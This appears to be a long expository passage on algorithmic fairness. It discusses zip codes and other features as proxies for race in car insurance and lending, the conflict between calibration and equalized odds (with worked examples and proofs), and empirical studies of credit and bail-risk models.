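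Some zip codes predict race much better than others. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study by the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, includes two Illinois zip codes that predict it well. In 60426, which covers Harvey, near Chicago, 94% of residents are nonwhite and 65% are Black. In 62379, which covers the small town of Warsaw, 6% are nonwhite and 1% are Black. Guessing "nonwhite" for every resident of Harvey and "white" for every resident of Warsaw would be right 94% of the time in both places. In a zip code that is half white and half nonwhite, guessing the same label for every resident would be right half the time.

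A more precise location can only help in guessing someone's race. That evenly mixed zip code might contain some blocks that are 90% white and others that are 90% nonwhite, in which case a street address would raise the accuracy from 50% to 90%. Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on the population where a company uses its model. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates strongly with race in the United States as a whole, not at all in Georgia, and strongly again in Atlanta.

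Zip code also helps a car insurer predict traffic, theft, repair costs and how often people claim. California lets insurers adjust prices for both the frequency of claims in an area and their average size. In the notation above, a real zip code usually has its own $\beta$ as well as the $\gamma\delta$ it picks up from race, and most of the argument over insurance prices is about how large each is.

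### Car insurance in minority zip codes

In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, found that car insurance cost 70% more on average in predominantly African American neighbourhoods than in other areas. An insurers' association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". Two years later, the investigative newsroom ProPublica tested that assertion in *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* by comparing prices with insurance claims in each zip code.

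The reporters collected the prices that large insurers quoted the same customer for liability cover across California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that supplied claims data by zip code. The customer was a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. The reporters measured risk in each zip code by dividing all insurers' liability payouts there by the number of insured cars. For each company, they fitted one curve relating price to risk in mostly minority zip codes and another for the rest, then compared the two curves among zip codes with high payouts.

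In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more on average in minority zip codes. Nine of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California charged at least that much more in risky minority zip codes than in similarly risky zip codes elsewhere. In Missouri, 21 of 25 had price gaps that risk did not appear to justify.

Insurance Journal (2017) reported that insurers and the state regulators of California and Illinois rejected ProPublica's method and conclusions. They objected particularly to the use of a single example driver. This objection is fairly weak because ProPublica repeated the analysis with 44 driver profiles and got similar results. The risk measure is a bigger problem because it combines all drivers in a zip code and all insurers, whereas a company prices a careful teacher on its own experience with people like her. ProPublica could check this against only one company's figures.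 Nationwide's own losses in California correlated only moderately with the state's (0.43), but using them widened the price gap at its subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. The fitted curves were also loose, which ProPublica took as a sign that premiums are only weakly related to risk, but a noisy measure of risk would have the same effect.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, reanalysed 98,441 of the quotes. They tested whether an insurer's quotes were independent of a zip code's minority share, given the zip code's average payout. This test has the same form as equalized odds but compares areas instead of people. The data clearly contradicted independence for seven of nine large insurers in California, all except Mercury and Berkshire Hathaway, which owns Geico. The data also contradicted it for every insurer they tested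 in Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago.

With so many quotes, however, a statistical test can detect a very small difference. For one company's property-damage cover, Ritov and colleagues estimated that minority customers paid $1.65 more than local risk would predict and white customers $1.54 less. The typical spread within each group was over $25. The estimate assumes that the company insured the same number of cars in every zip code, which they call clearly unrealistic. It also averages over all zip codes, while ProPublica's larger gaps outside Illinois appeared only in the riskiest ones. The pattern is widespread in these four states, but how much it affects a typical customer's price is much less certain.

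A racial gap in prices that remains after adjusting for risk can arise without a model inferring who is Black. California lets insurers pool zip codes that have too few claims to give reliable figures, and the companies with the largest gaps there said in their filings that they did so. A risky zip code with few policyholders can then get its region's average price, which is often lower than the state's risk estimate would suggest. If such zip codes are mostly white, pooling alone produces a racial gap.

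Rules on pricing by location also make a difference. Since 1972 Illinois has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily-injury cover throughout Chicago, although the price of property-damage cover can still vary. Across Illinois, State Farm's main car insurer charged 19% more in risky minority zip codes than in similar areas, but within Chicago it charged slightly less.

Location still strongly affects insurance prices. Illinois insurers start from a base rate and multiply it by a series of factors. In the recent filings that ORCAA examined, the average zip code factor for bodily-injury cover was 1.59 in Harvey and 0.62 in Warsaw. Applied to a $100 base rate, these factors give $159 and $62. ORCAA chose these places because their factors are among the highest and lowest in the state, and it did not adjust for claims, so the comparison shows how much zip code can change a price but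 not how much of that change is due to race.

Comparing adjacent zip codes removes some of the differences between city and countryside. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) did this in ten cities and found that drivers with perfect records paid about 23% more on the side that had half the income and was 60% less white. Income and race change together at these boundaries, so the 23% can't be attributed to either one. According to Real Estate News' *Homeowners insurance ‘redlining’ demands scrutiny, report says* (2026), the group later found that average home insurance premiums were 16% higher in majority-Black communities and 30% higher in majority-Hispanic ones than in majority-white ones. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) associates the gap with small rating territories and wants states to bar insurers from pricing by zip code or any smaller area.

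Michigan has banned zip codes from car insurance pricing, but its law lets insurers group risks "by territory". The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) found that drivers in Black neighbourhoods, especially around Detroit, still paid far more because of where they lived. It found no evidence that insurers had treated anyone differently on purpose.

Washington, DC, goes further and has long prohibited territorial rating. Its insurance regulator, DISB, collected data on 2019 to 2021 policies covering one driver and one car, and inferred each driver's race statistically. DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* gives average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers and $705 for white drivers, a ratio of 1.46. Accounting for age, driving record, past claims, type of policy and other factors reduced the gap only from $326 to $271. DISB suspects that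 other correlates of race contribute to the remaining gap, such as credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners, but it had no data on them. About 74% of white households in the United States own their homes, compared with 45% of Black and Latino households.

The insurers' best evidence comes from the same examination, which found that average losses were 2.38 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers. The gap in premiums was smaller, so Black drivers as a group paid less per dollar of claims. DISB does not believe that race itself makes anyone a riskier driver, and it wants to study the causes of the claims, including the city's roads. But as with the credit scores in the previous section, a group can pay too little relative to its total losses while its many members who never make a claim pay more than similar people elsewhere.

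### Weak features in combination

Even without zip code, a model can infer a person's group from other features. Suppose a dataset has many yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of one group and 40% of another, and unrelated to one another within each group. If the groups are the same size, one such feature identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote of 25 features is right 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. Real features overlap, as income and neighbourhood do, so accuracy rises more slowly. Still, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) remark in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that, with enough inputs, any protected class can be expected to be predictable.

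Some combinations are much more revealing than their parts. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found one in a much-used set of German credit records. No woman in the data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so those two facts together identify an applicant as a man. One male applicant in their example is rated a good credit risk because of five features that include these two. The explanation never mentions sex, but it could only ever apply to men. (The rule is a fact about one set of records, and a larger sample would no doubt contain single women who want cars.)

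*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features together reveal a person's sex. A school admitted only boys until a certain year, then began to admit girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age predicts sex well on its own, but everyone who attended and is over that age is male. A compliance officer who checked each feature separately would miss that the combination is a proxy for sex.

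A model's ability to use a combination of features as a proxy depends partly on the type of model. Tschantz considers an attribute that equals the product of two features. A linear model, which only adds up its inputs, could not easily reconstruct that attribute, while a model that can multiply the two features could recover it exactly. More flexible models are generally better at finding such proxies, though they don't always rely more heavily on any particular feature.

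Names, photographs and free text hold many such clues. First names usually indicate sex and often hint at ethnicity or age. Weerts and colleagues expect that modern methods could accurately predict skin colour from images of faces. A job application may mention a women's football team, a mosque or a historically Black college, and its vocabulary and grammar may suggest where the writer grew up. When a language model scores the full text, there is no separate column for race or sex to delete, and removing every explicit mention of them would leave most of these clues in place.

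### What a feature could reveal and what a model does with it

If nearly every feature is a potential proxy, calling one a proxy isn't very informative. Weerts and colleagues, building on Tschantz, distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from a feature or set of features, from proxy use, which is how much the model's predictions depend on that feature. Face photographs have a high capacity to reveal skin colour, but a model trained on them to detect glasses may make no use of that capacity.

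An average score for a proxy can hide how well it reveals a protected attribute for some people. Weerts and colleagues scored proxies in the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, on a scale from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The best single proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271 because most of its categories reveal little about sex, but the categories "husband" and "wife" reveal it almost without fail. A perfect match can also be misleading when the sample is small. For example, all 23 people in the data who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander.

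Datta and colleagues illustrate proxy use with imaginary banks in a city that has two mostly white and two mostly Black zip codes. One bank decides on loans by race. Another lends only in the two mostly white zip codes, which has much the same effect. A third lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code. It has the same information about race as the second bank, but it does not use zip code as a proxy for race because its choice of zip codes is unrelated to race.

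The fourth bank uses zip code to tell white applicants from Black ones, and hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down. The share of offers no longer differs by race, so the bank would pass demographic parity, and an auditor who saw only its decisions could easily confuse it with the third bank. Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the model for an intermediate calculation that both correlates with race and affects the result.

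They also require the match to run in both directions. A full zip code predicts race, but race doesn't predict the full zip code, because many zip codes share the same racial makeup. The proxy is the part of the information the model extracts, such as "lives in one of the two white zip codes". Tschantz explains the idea with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but not vice versa. On this account the proxy is the locker room, which a model could work out from the number.

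In the two-zip-code lending example, capacity is 80%, the share of applicants whose group zip code identifies correctly, and use is 0.12, the amount the score rises when an applicant moves from south to north. Neither number is an error rate. With a cut-off of 0.70, the lender would approve everyone, so the true and false positive rates would be equal across groups, but capacity and use would be unchanged.

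### When is it proxy discrimination?

People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether a model discriminates by proxy. In older American usage, "proxy discrimination" meant deliberate discrimination, as when a lender picked neighbourhoods because of who lived in them. Machine learning rarely involves such a motive, and researchers have proposed several other criteria to replace it.

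The loosest definition of a proxy requires only a statistical association with the protected attribute. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who founded ORCAA, has called zip code a proxy for race in this sense. This definition is easy to apply and doesn't require a theory of how the association arose, but it is too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the allele that causes sickle cell anaemia. The test has capacity, because the allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, and use, because a model that predicts the disease will depend heavily on it. Yet it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race when it bears directly on the disease.

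Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, instead define proxies using a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. A proxy is a variable downstream of the protected attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy". The choice is a moral one, and they describe two starting points for it. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a variable accepted as legitimate, while someone more benevolent accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

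In University admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. Under the same diagram, choice of department explains the gap if it is a legitimate reason for a difference, but the gap remains a problem if that choice is itself a product of unequal treatment.

Proxy discrimination, for Kilbertus and colleagues, occurs when intervening on the proxy would change the distribution of predictions $R$. They write this with Judea Pearl's "do" notation, in which $do(P=p)$ means setting the proxy $P$ to the value $p$ whatever its usual causes. A model is free of proxy discrimination if

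$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } p'.$$

The condition includes effects that pass through other features. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's university subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Suppose studying computer science gives people two more years of experience by the time they apply, and the model adds five points for each year. Changing an applicant's subject to computer science then raises the score by ten points, even if the model ignores the subject. Deleting a proxy therefore satisfies the condition only if the proxy doesn't affect any remaining feature.

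Defining proxies by causal descent leaves out some cases that many people would want to include. Tschantz mentions an employer that tries to avoid workers with high healthcare costs by asking whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness doesn't cause low costs or result from them, but good health causes both. Zip code is also an awkward case. If an estate agent steered a family away from a white neighbourhood, the family's race helped cause its zip code. But a person who still lives where they grew up got both their race and their address from their parents, and it isn't obvious that one caused the other. Some philosophers and social scientists object to putting race in a causal diagram at all, because they think it isn't a simple property that could change while everything else stayed the same.

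The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination occurs when a feature's predictive power comes at least partly from its association with the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues contrast two examples. A car insurer might find that part-time work predicts fewer claims, because women are more likely to work part-time and tend to drive more safely. This is proxy discrimination, because the feature is useful only as a sign of the driver's sex. An employer might find that vocabulary in application letters predicts who is qualified, because education improves vocabulary. If education also makes people less religious, the employer will reject believers more often. But vocabulary is useful here as a sign of education, so Prince and Schwarcz would put this under the wider heading of indirect discrimination.

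Tschantz turns their idea into a check on data. A proxy should not predict the outcome among people of the same group, but group should still predict the outcome among people with the same value of the proxy. Zip code in the lending example meets both conditions. Within group 0, 90% repay in both the north and the south, while within the north, 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 repay. If living in the north itself raised the repayment rate by 3 percentage points, zip code would predict repayment slightly within each group, and four-fifths of its coefficient would still come from race. In real car insurance, zip code probably also reflects both race and an effect of its own, in unknown proportions.

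Criminal records are harder to classify as proxies. Wang and colleagues trained a model without race on 5,278 records from Florida to predict whether people would be arrested again within two years. Its average score was 0.543 for Black people and 0.438 for white people. They found evidence that the number of prior offences contributed to the gap, and suggest that the model may be using it to discriminate. The number of prior offences is a proxy for race in the loose sense, since the Black people in the data had more of them on average, but it was also strongly correlated with rearrest. For Prince and Schwarcz, the question would be whether that correlation weakens among people of the same race.

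We can't use equalized odds to decide between these accounts. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal stories can produce the same joint distribution of group, features, outcome and prediction. In one, the attribute may influence the prediction only through a variable people accept as legitimate, while in the other it also does so through a path they reject. Every statistic computed from the data, including both error rates, would be identical. After comparing the rival definitions, Tschantz concludes that none is clearly right and that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns.

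## Why an accurate blind score can have unequal error rates without any proxy

Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant has savings. In both groups, 80% of applicants with savings repay, and 20% of those without savings do. The lender gives each applicant the matching score, 0.8 or 0.2, and approves those who score 0.8. It has no record of race, and a record would not help, because race does not change the chance of repayment once the lender knows whether an applicant has savings. The groups differ only in how many people have savings, 70% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. The counts for 1,000 invented applicants from each group are as follows.

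| | Group 0, approved | Group 0, declined | Group 1, approved | Group 1, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays ($Y=1$) | 560 | 60 | 240 | 140 |
| Defaults ($Y=0$) | 140 | 240 | 60 | 560 |
| All | 700 | 300 | 300 | 700 |

The true positive rate is 90% in group 0 (560 of 620) and 63% in group 1 (240 of 380). The false positive rate is 37% in group 0 (140 of 380) and 10% in group 1 (60 of 620).

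Savings correlate with group, so they are a proxy in the loosest sense. But a model with access to race would give each applicant the same score as the blind model does, so deleting race changed no decisions or error rates.

The score also predicts equally well for both groups. The lender is right about 800 of 1,000 people in each, and the AUC is 0.77 in both. But 140 of the 200 mistakes in group 0 are loans to people who default, while 140 of the 200 in group 1 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

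The true positive rates differ because savings are more common in group 0. People with savings outnumber those without by 7 to 3 in group 0, while the ratio is 3 to 7 in group 1. People with savings are four times as likely to repay, so these odds are four times as high among repayers. They become 28 to 3 in group 0 and 12 to 7 in group 1, which correspond to true positive rates of 90% and 63%. Most people without savings don't repay in either group, but group 1 has more people without savings, so a larger share of its repayers lack them.

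### Calibration against equal error rates

The lender's scores are calibrated within each group, since 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay and 20% of those who score 0.2 do. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score violates even a weak version of equalized odds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The weak version requires only that repayers have the same average score in every group, and that defaulters do too.

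The proof is short. In a group with base rate $p$, let $u$ be the average score of repayers and $v$ the average score of defaulters. The average score of the whole group is $pu + (1-p)v$, and calibration makes that equal to the share who repay:

$$pu + (1-p)v = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{v}{1-u} = \frac{p}{1-p} \quad \text{if } u<1.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is $u=1$ and $v=0$, where the lender gives every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. In the savings example, repayers' scores average 0.74 in group 0 and 0.58 in group 1, while defaulters' scores average 0.42 and 0.26. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

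Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version for yes-or-no decisions while studying COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. It uses the positive predictive value, or PPV, which in lending is the share of approved applicants who repay. Approved repayers make up $p \times \text{TPR}$ of a group and approved defaulters make up $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. The ratio of the two is $\text{PPV}/(1-\text{PPV})$, which rearranges to

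$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate unless no defaulter gets a loan. The lender in the example has a PPV of 80% in both groups. The base rates are 62% in group 0 and 38% in group 1, so if the true positive rates were equal, group 0's false positive rate would be about 2.7 times group 1's.

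A calibrated score with several values can have different PPVs above a cut-off, so it can satisfy equalized odds at one cut-off by coincidence. Suppose group 0 has a base rate of 60% and scores of 0.86 and 0.27, while group 1 has a base rate of 40% and scores of 0.73 and 0.14. With the right number of people at each score, a cut-off of 0.5 approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The score can't satisfy equalized odds at every cut-off, because the two groups would then also have the same average score among repayers and the same average among defaulters.

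### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

Training a model to minimize prediction error also calibrates its scores wherever the features allow it, even if the lender doesn't aim for calibration. Suppose people in group 1 with a score of 0.8 repaid only 70% of the time. A model that could identify them, from their group or from other features, would make better predictions by lowering their scores to 0.7.

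Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this into a bound. Let $L(f)$ be the average squared error of a score $f$, and $L^*$ that of the best possible score using both the features and the group. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual repayment rate among people in their group with that score. It satisfies

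$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*}.$$

A score whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible is therefore off by at most 0.04 on average.

The excess error $L(f)-L^*$ has three parts. One comes from limited training data and another from too simple a model, and a lender can reduce both. The third is the predictive value that group membership would add to the features. It is zero in the savings example, so a blind model can become perfectly calibrated. In the first aptitude test, people who passed had a 90% chance of doing well in one group and 60% in the other. A blind model would give them all a score of 0.75, so it would be miscalibrated by 0.15 in both groups, however much data it had.

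Proxies reduce this third part, so they can make a blind score better calibrated. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Adult census data to predict who earned over $50,000. Leaving out sex or race made the scores only slightly less calibrated, perhaps partly because the data also record who is a husband or a wife.

The same training does nothing to close the gap in error rates. For the best possible score, Liu and colleagues show that the average difference between a group's mean score and the overall mean, among people with the same outcome, is at least

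$$\frac{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X, A)]}{\text{Var}(Y)} \times E\,|p_A - \bar{p}|.$$

The first factor is the share of the variation in outcomes that nobody could predict from the features and the group. The second is the average distance of a group's base rate from the overall rate $\bar{p}$. In the savings example they are 0.64 and 0.12, and their product, 0.077, equals the gap in the lender's scores. When Liu and colleagues added training examples in the Adult data, calibration improved but this gap did not shrink.

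They conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for people who already expect ordinary machine learning to be fair. When a regulator tests a model for calibration, the result mostly reflects how well the model was trained.

### Two scenarios that no test can tell apart

The savings example seems innocent because we know what the feature is. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show how much that judgment depends on knowing the feature. They code group ($A$) and outcome as 1 or −1. Half of the people have $A=1$, and the chance of a good outcome is 88% for them and 12% for everyone else.

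In the profiling scenario, an insurer has the same two features as in the earlier example, a driving record and the language spoken at home. Here the language matches group membership exactly, and the driving record equals the outcome plus random noise. The most accurate score is the sum of the two features, which a blind model can compute. People with the same driving record therefore get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

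In the wealth scenario, a lender knows only each person's wealth, $x$, and the chance of repayment is $P(Y=1 \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-2x})$ in both groups. People with $A=1$ are wealthier on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so two people with the same wealth get the same score.

In both scenarios, the scores of people in group $a$ with outcome $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $a+y$ and variance 1. A cut-off of 0 therefore gives identical results, even though most people would object to the first score more than to the second.

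| | Mean score, $Y=1$ | Approved, $Y=1$ | Mean score, $Y=-1$ | Approved, $Y=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=1$ | 2 | 97.7% | 0 | 50% |
| $A=-1$ | 0 | 50% | −2 | 2.3% |

To see that the match is exact, write $\varphi$ for the density of a standard normal variable. In the profiling scenario, the joint density of outcome $y$ and score $r$ within group $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{ay}}{e^{a}+e^{-a}}\,\varphi(r-a-y) \;=\; \frac{e^{-1/2}\,\varphi(r-a)}{e^{a}+e^{-a}}\; e^{ry}.$$

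The equality comes from expanding the square in $\varphi$ and using $y^2=1$. On the right, $y$ appears only in $e^{ry}$, so the chance of a good outcome at score $r$ is $e^r/(e^r+e^{-r})$, or $1/(1+e^{-2r})$, in every group. This is the repayment rule in the wealth scenario. Hardt and colleagues also chose each group's wealth distribution to match its score distribution in the profiling scenario, so the joint distribution of score, group and outcome is the same in both scenarios.

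Any test that uses only those three variables must give the same result for both scores. Both fail equalized odds, but both would pass a calibration test, since people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome in either group. So an auditor who relies on error rates will flag the lender that looks only at wealth, and one who relies on calibration will pass the insurer that profiles.

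In both cases, the best score that satisfies equalized odds is the original score minus $A$. For the insurer, subtracting $A$ removes the language spoken at home and leaves the driving record. But for the lender, it takes a point from everyone in the wealthier group and gives a point to everyone else, so people from different groups with equal wealth get unequal scores. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

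As with the two causal stories of Kilbertus and colleagues, seeing the features would not settle the matter, because wealth in one scenario has the same distribution as the sum of the two features in the other. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness therefore requires an explicit causal model. They also acknowledge that the data usually can't confirm the assumptions needed to say how a particular person would have fared in another group.

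### Do unequal error rates show discrimination?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They start from what a decision-maker should do with an accurate score. If a lender gains $g$ from a repaid loan and loses $l$ from a default, a loan to someone with repayment probability $r$ pays off on average when $rg > (1-r)l$, that is, when

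$$r > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Using this cut-off for everyone holds all applicants to one standard. The error rates then depend entirely on what share of each group is at each level of risk. The average of a group's risk distribution is its base rate, whatever features the lender uses, so groups with different base rates must have different distributions.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. On this view, discrimination happens at the margin, when applicants near the cut-off face different standards because of their group. Error rates, however, average over everybody, including people far from the cut-off whose treatment was never in doubt. In the savings example, the lender sets the same bar for both groups, even though true positive rates of 90% and 63% might suggest a higher bar for group 1.

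Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a much longer version under the same title, give a medical example. They estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it, so the false positive rates differ. Closing such gaps would require different cut-offs for the two groups. To screen both groups at the same rate, for instance, doctors would need cut-offs of about 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, while some White patients at lower risk would have a needless one.

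Dropping race doesn't produce a single standard here either. Asian patients have a higher rate of diabetes than White patients of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that a 1.5% cut-off on a race-blind score corresponds to a diabetes risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Unlike the score based on savings, this one is inaccurate for both groups.

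They also prove that for "almost every" set of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are coincidences that a small change in the distributions would remove. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it rules out only exact equality, and even a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point counts as unequal. It doesn't help a regulator decide whether a gap of 27 points, as in the savings example, is acceptable.

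Hardt and colleagues had already given a reason to care about such gaps even when the score is accurate. The lender turns away 140 people in group 1 who would have repaid, because it can't tell them from the 560 who would default. Those 140 can do little about this. The lender could look for better information, but has little reason to if the group is small or the current model is profitable enough. Equalized odds makes the lender pay for its lack of information, because the lender can then use a score only as well as that score works for the worst-served group. Hardt and colleagues call this transferring the "burden of uncertainty" to the decision-maker.

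Better information would narrow the gaps. Suppose the lender finds features that let it give everyone a calibrated score of 0.95 or 0.05, while base rates stay at 62% and 38%. The true positive rates become 97% and 92%, and the false positive rates 8% and 3%. Both gaps fall from 27 points to about 5, although the groups still repay at different rates. Liu and colleagues found that more records of the same kind would not narrow the gaps this way.

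Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the incentive can reward worse predictions. They modelled the risk of violent reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, where a positive prediction is the unfavourable one. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. So a higher false positive rate doesn't show that a score is less informative about a group. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average score. With the cut-off held at 25%, the false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

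This is a good objection to judging a model by its false positive rate alone. It is weaker against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates, because the pooling also reduced the share of future reoffenders above the cut-off. But a decision-maker can satisfy equalized odds by serving one group worse instead of the other better, so it has an incentive to find better features only if making more mistakes would be worse for it than the work of finding them.

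Another of their objections applies to either rate. Suppose prosecutors began charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and judges released them all because their risk of violence was low. This policy would arguably harm Black people, yet it would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants, because the number wrongly detained would stay the same while the number who would not reoffend grew.

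### What each side concedes

The critics don't offer calibration as a substitute, because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, a bank could discriminate with perfectly calibrated scores by ignoring information. In the savings example, a lender could give everyone in group 1 the group's average score of 0.38. The score would remain calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 1,000 members of the group, including the 240 repayers with savings. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain redlining this way, since a bank that used only zip code could do much the same in a segregated city. The lender that ignored group 1's savings would fail equalized odds, with true positive rates of 90% and zero, but so would the honest lender.

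They also accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in base rates, and that a single cut-off may be wrong where decisions have wider effects. For example, a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups. The 2023 version adds that agreement about the costs and benefits of a decision is "perhaps the exception rather than the rule". Diabetes screening is an exception because the doctor and the patient want the same thing. A lender and a creditworthy applicant it turns down want different things, so the argument for a single cut-off is weaker in lending than in medicine.

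Hardt and colleagues do not treat a violation of equalized odds as proof of unfairness, and they acknowledge that correcting the score in the wealth scenario is a form of affirmative action. They defend the correction as a reasonable way to encourage better models. Someone who thinks people with equal wealth should always get equal treatment will probably not be persuaded.

Both sides also depend on the recorded outcome. The savings example assumes that outcome and group are independent once the features are known, or $Y \perp A \mid X$. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption "We're All Equal" and shows how biased records can hide it. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list a quarter of group 1's repayers as defaulters. Applicants with savings would then appear to have an 80% chance of repaying in group 0 but only 60% in group 1, although the true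 figure is 80% in both. Biased selection has a similar effect. If defaulters in group 1 were twice as likely as repayers to end up in the data, that group's 80% would appear as 67%.

Favier and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence. Loftus and colleagues note that calibration protects against biased records no better than equalized odds does.

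## What happened to error rates in models that did not use the attribute

Testing whether a model that does not use the protected attribute satisfies equalized odds requires data on each person's group and actual outcome. Few studies have both. The rest measure something related, such as how many people the model selects from each group, or how it treats applicants whom the researchers have made equally qualified on paper.

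### A lender and a bail court

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest, a logistic regression, excluded sensitive attributes but still had an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165, meaning that the true positive rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for a marginalized "ethno-socioeconomic" subgroup than for other applicants. That gap alone violates equalized odds, regardless of the approval rates among defaulters. The subgroup's overall approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants (the disparate-impact ratio).

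A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its disparate-impact ratio was only 0.58. The more flexible model could have been better at picking out the subgroup from combinations of features, or the subgroup could default more often and the model detected more of those defaults. The ratio can't be used to decide between these explanations because it is calculated from approvals, not repayments. Because the subgroup is defined partly by economic position, ordinary facts about income and debt probably come close to identifying it.

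Bail decisions allow a more direct test. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. They built a typical risk model, a linear regression that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest if released before trial. Its 12 inputs covered criminal history and the current charge, but not race.

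The courts released 72% of defendants, so nobody knows what the other 28% would have done. Arnold and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. No judge released everyone, but some released 85% or more. The researchers plotted misconduct among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate of all defendants. They used the same method to estimate the relationship between misconduct and each input.

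They then measured how far scores $R$ differ by race among people with the same outcome, using the regression

$$R = \alpha + \Delta A + \phi Y + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is 1 for Black defendants and $Y$ is 1 for those who would commit misconduct. The coefficient $\Delta$ averages the racial gap among people who would and the gap among people who wouldn't, so it is a version of equalized odds for scores. It came to 2.5 percentage points, which made Black defendants' scores 8% higher than those of white defendants with the same outcome. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no recommendations at the city's average detention rate, the model recommended release about 5% less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome.

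Because the model is linear, the gap splits exactly into one part per input:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the weight the model gives to input $k$, and $\Gamma_k$ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same outcome. For example, a prior felony conviction raises the score, and Black defendants are more likely to have one than white defendants with the same outcome. All 12 inputs differed by race in this way, and nearly all of the differences raised Black defendants' scores, so their effects mostly added up instead of canceling out.

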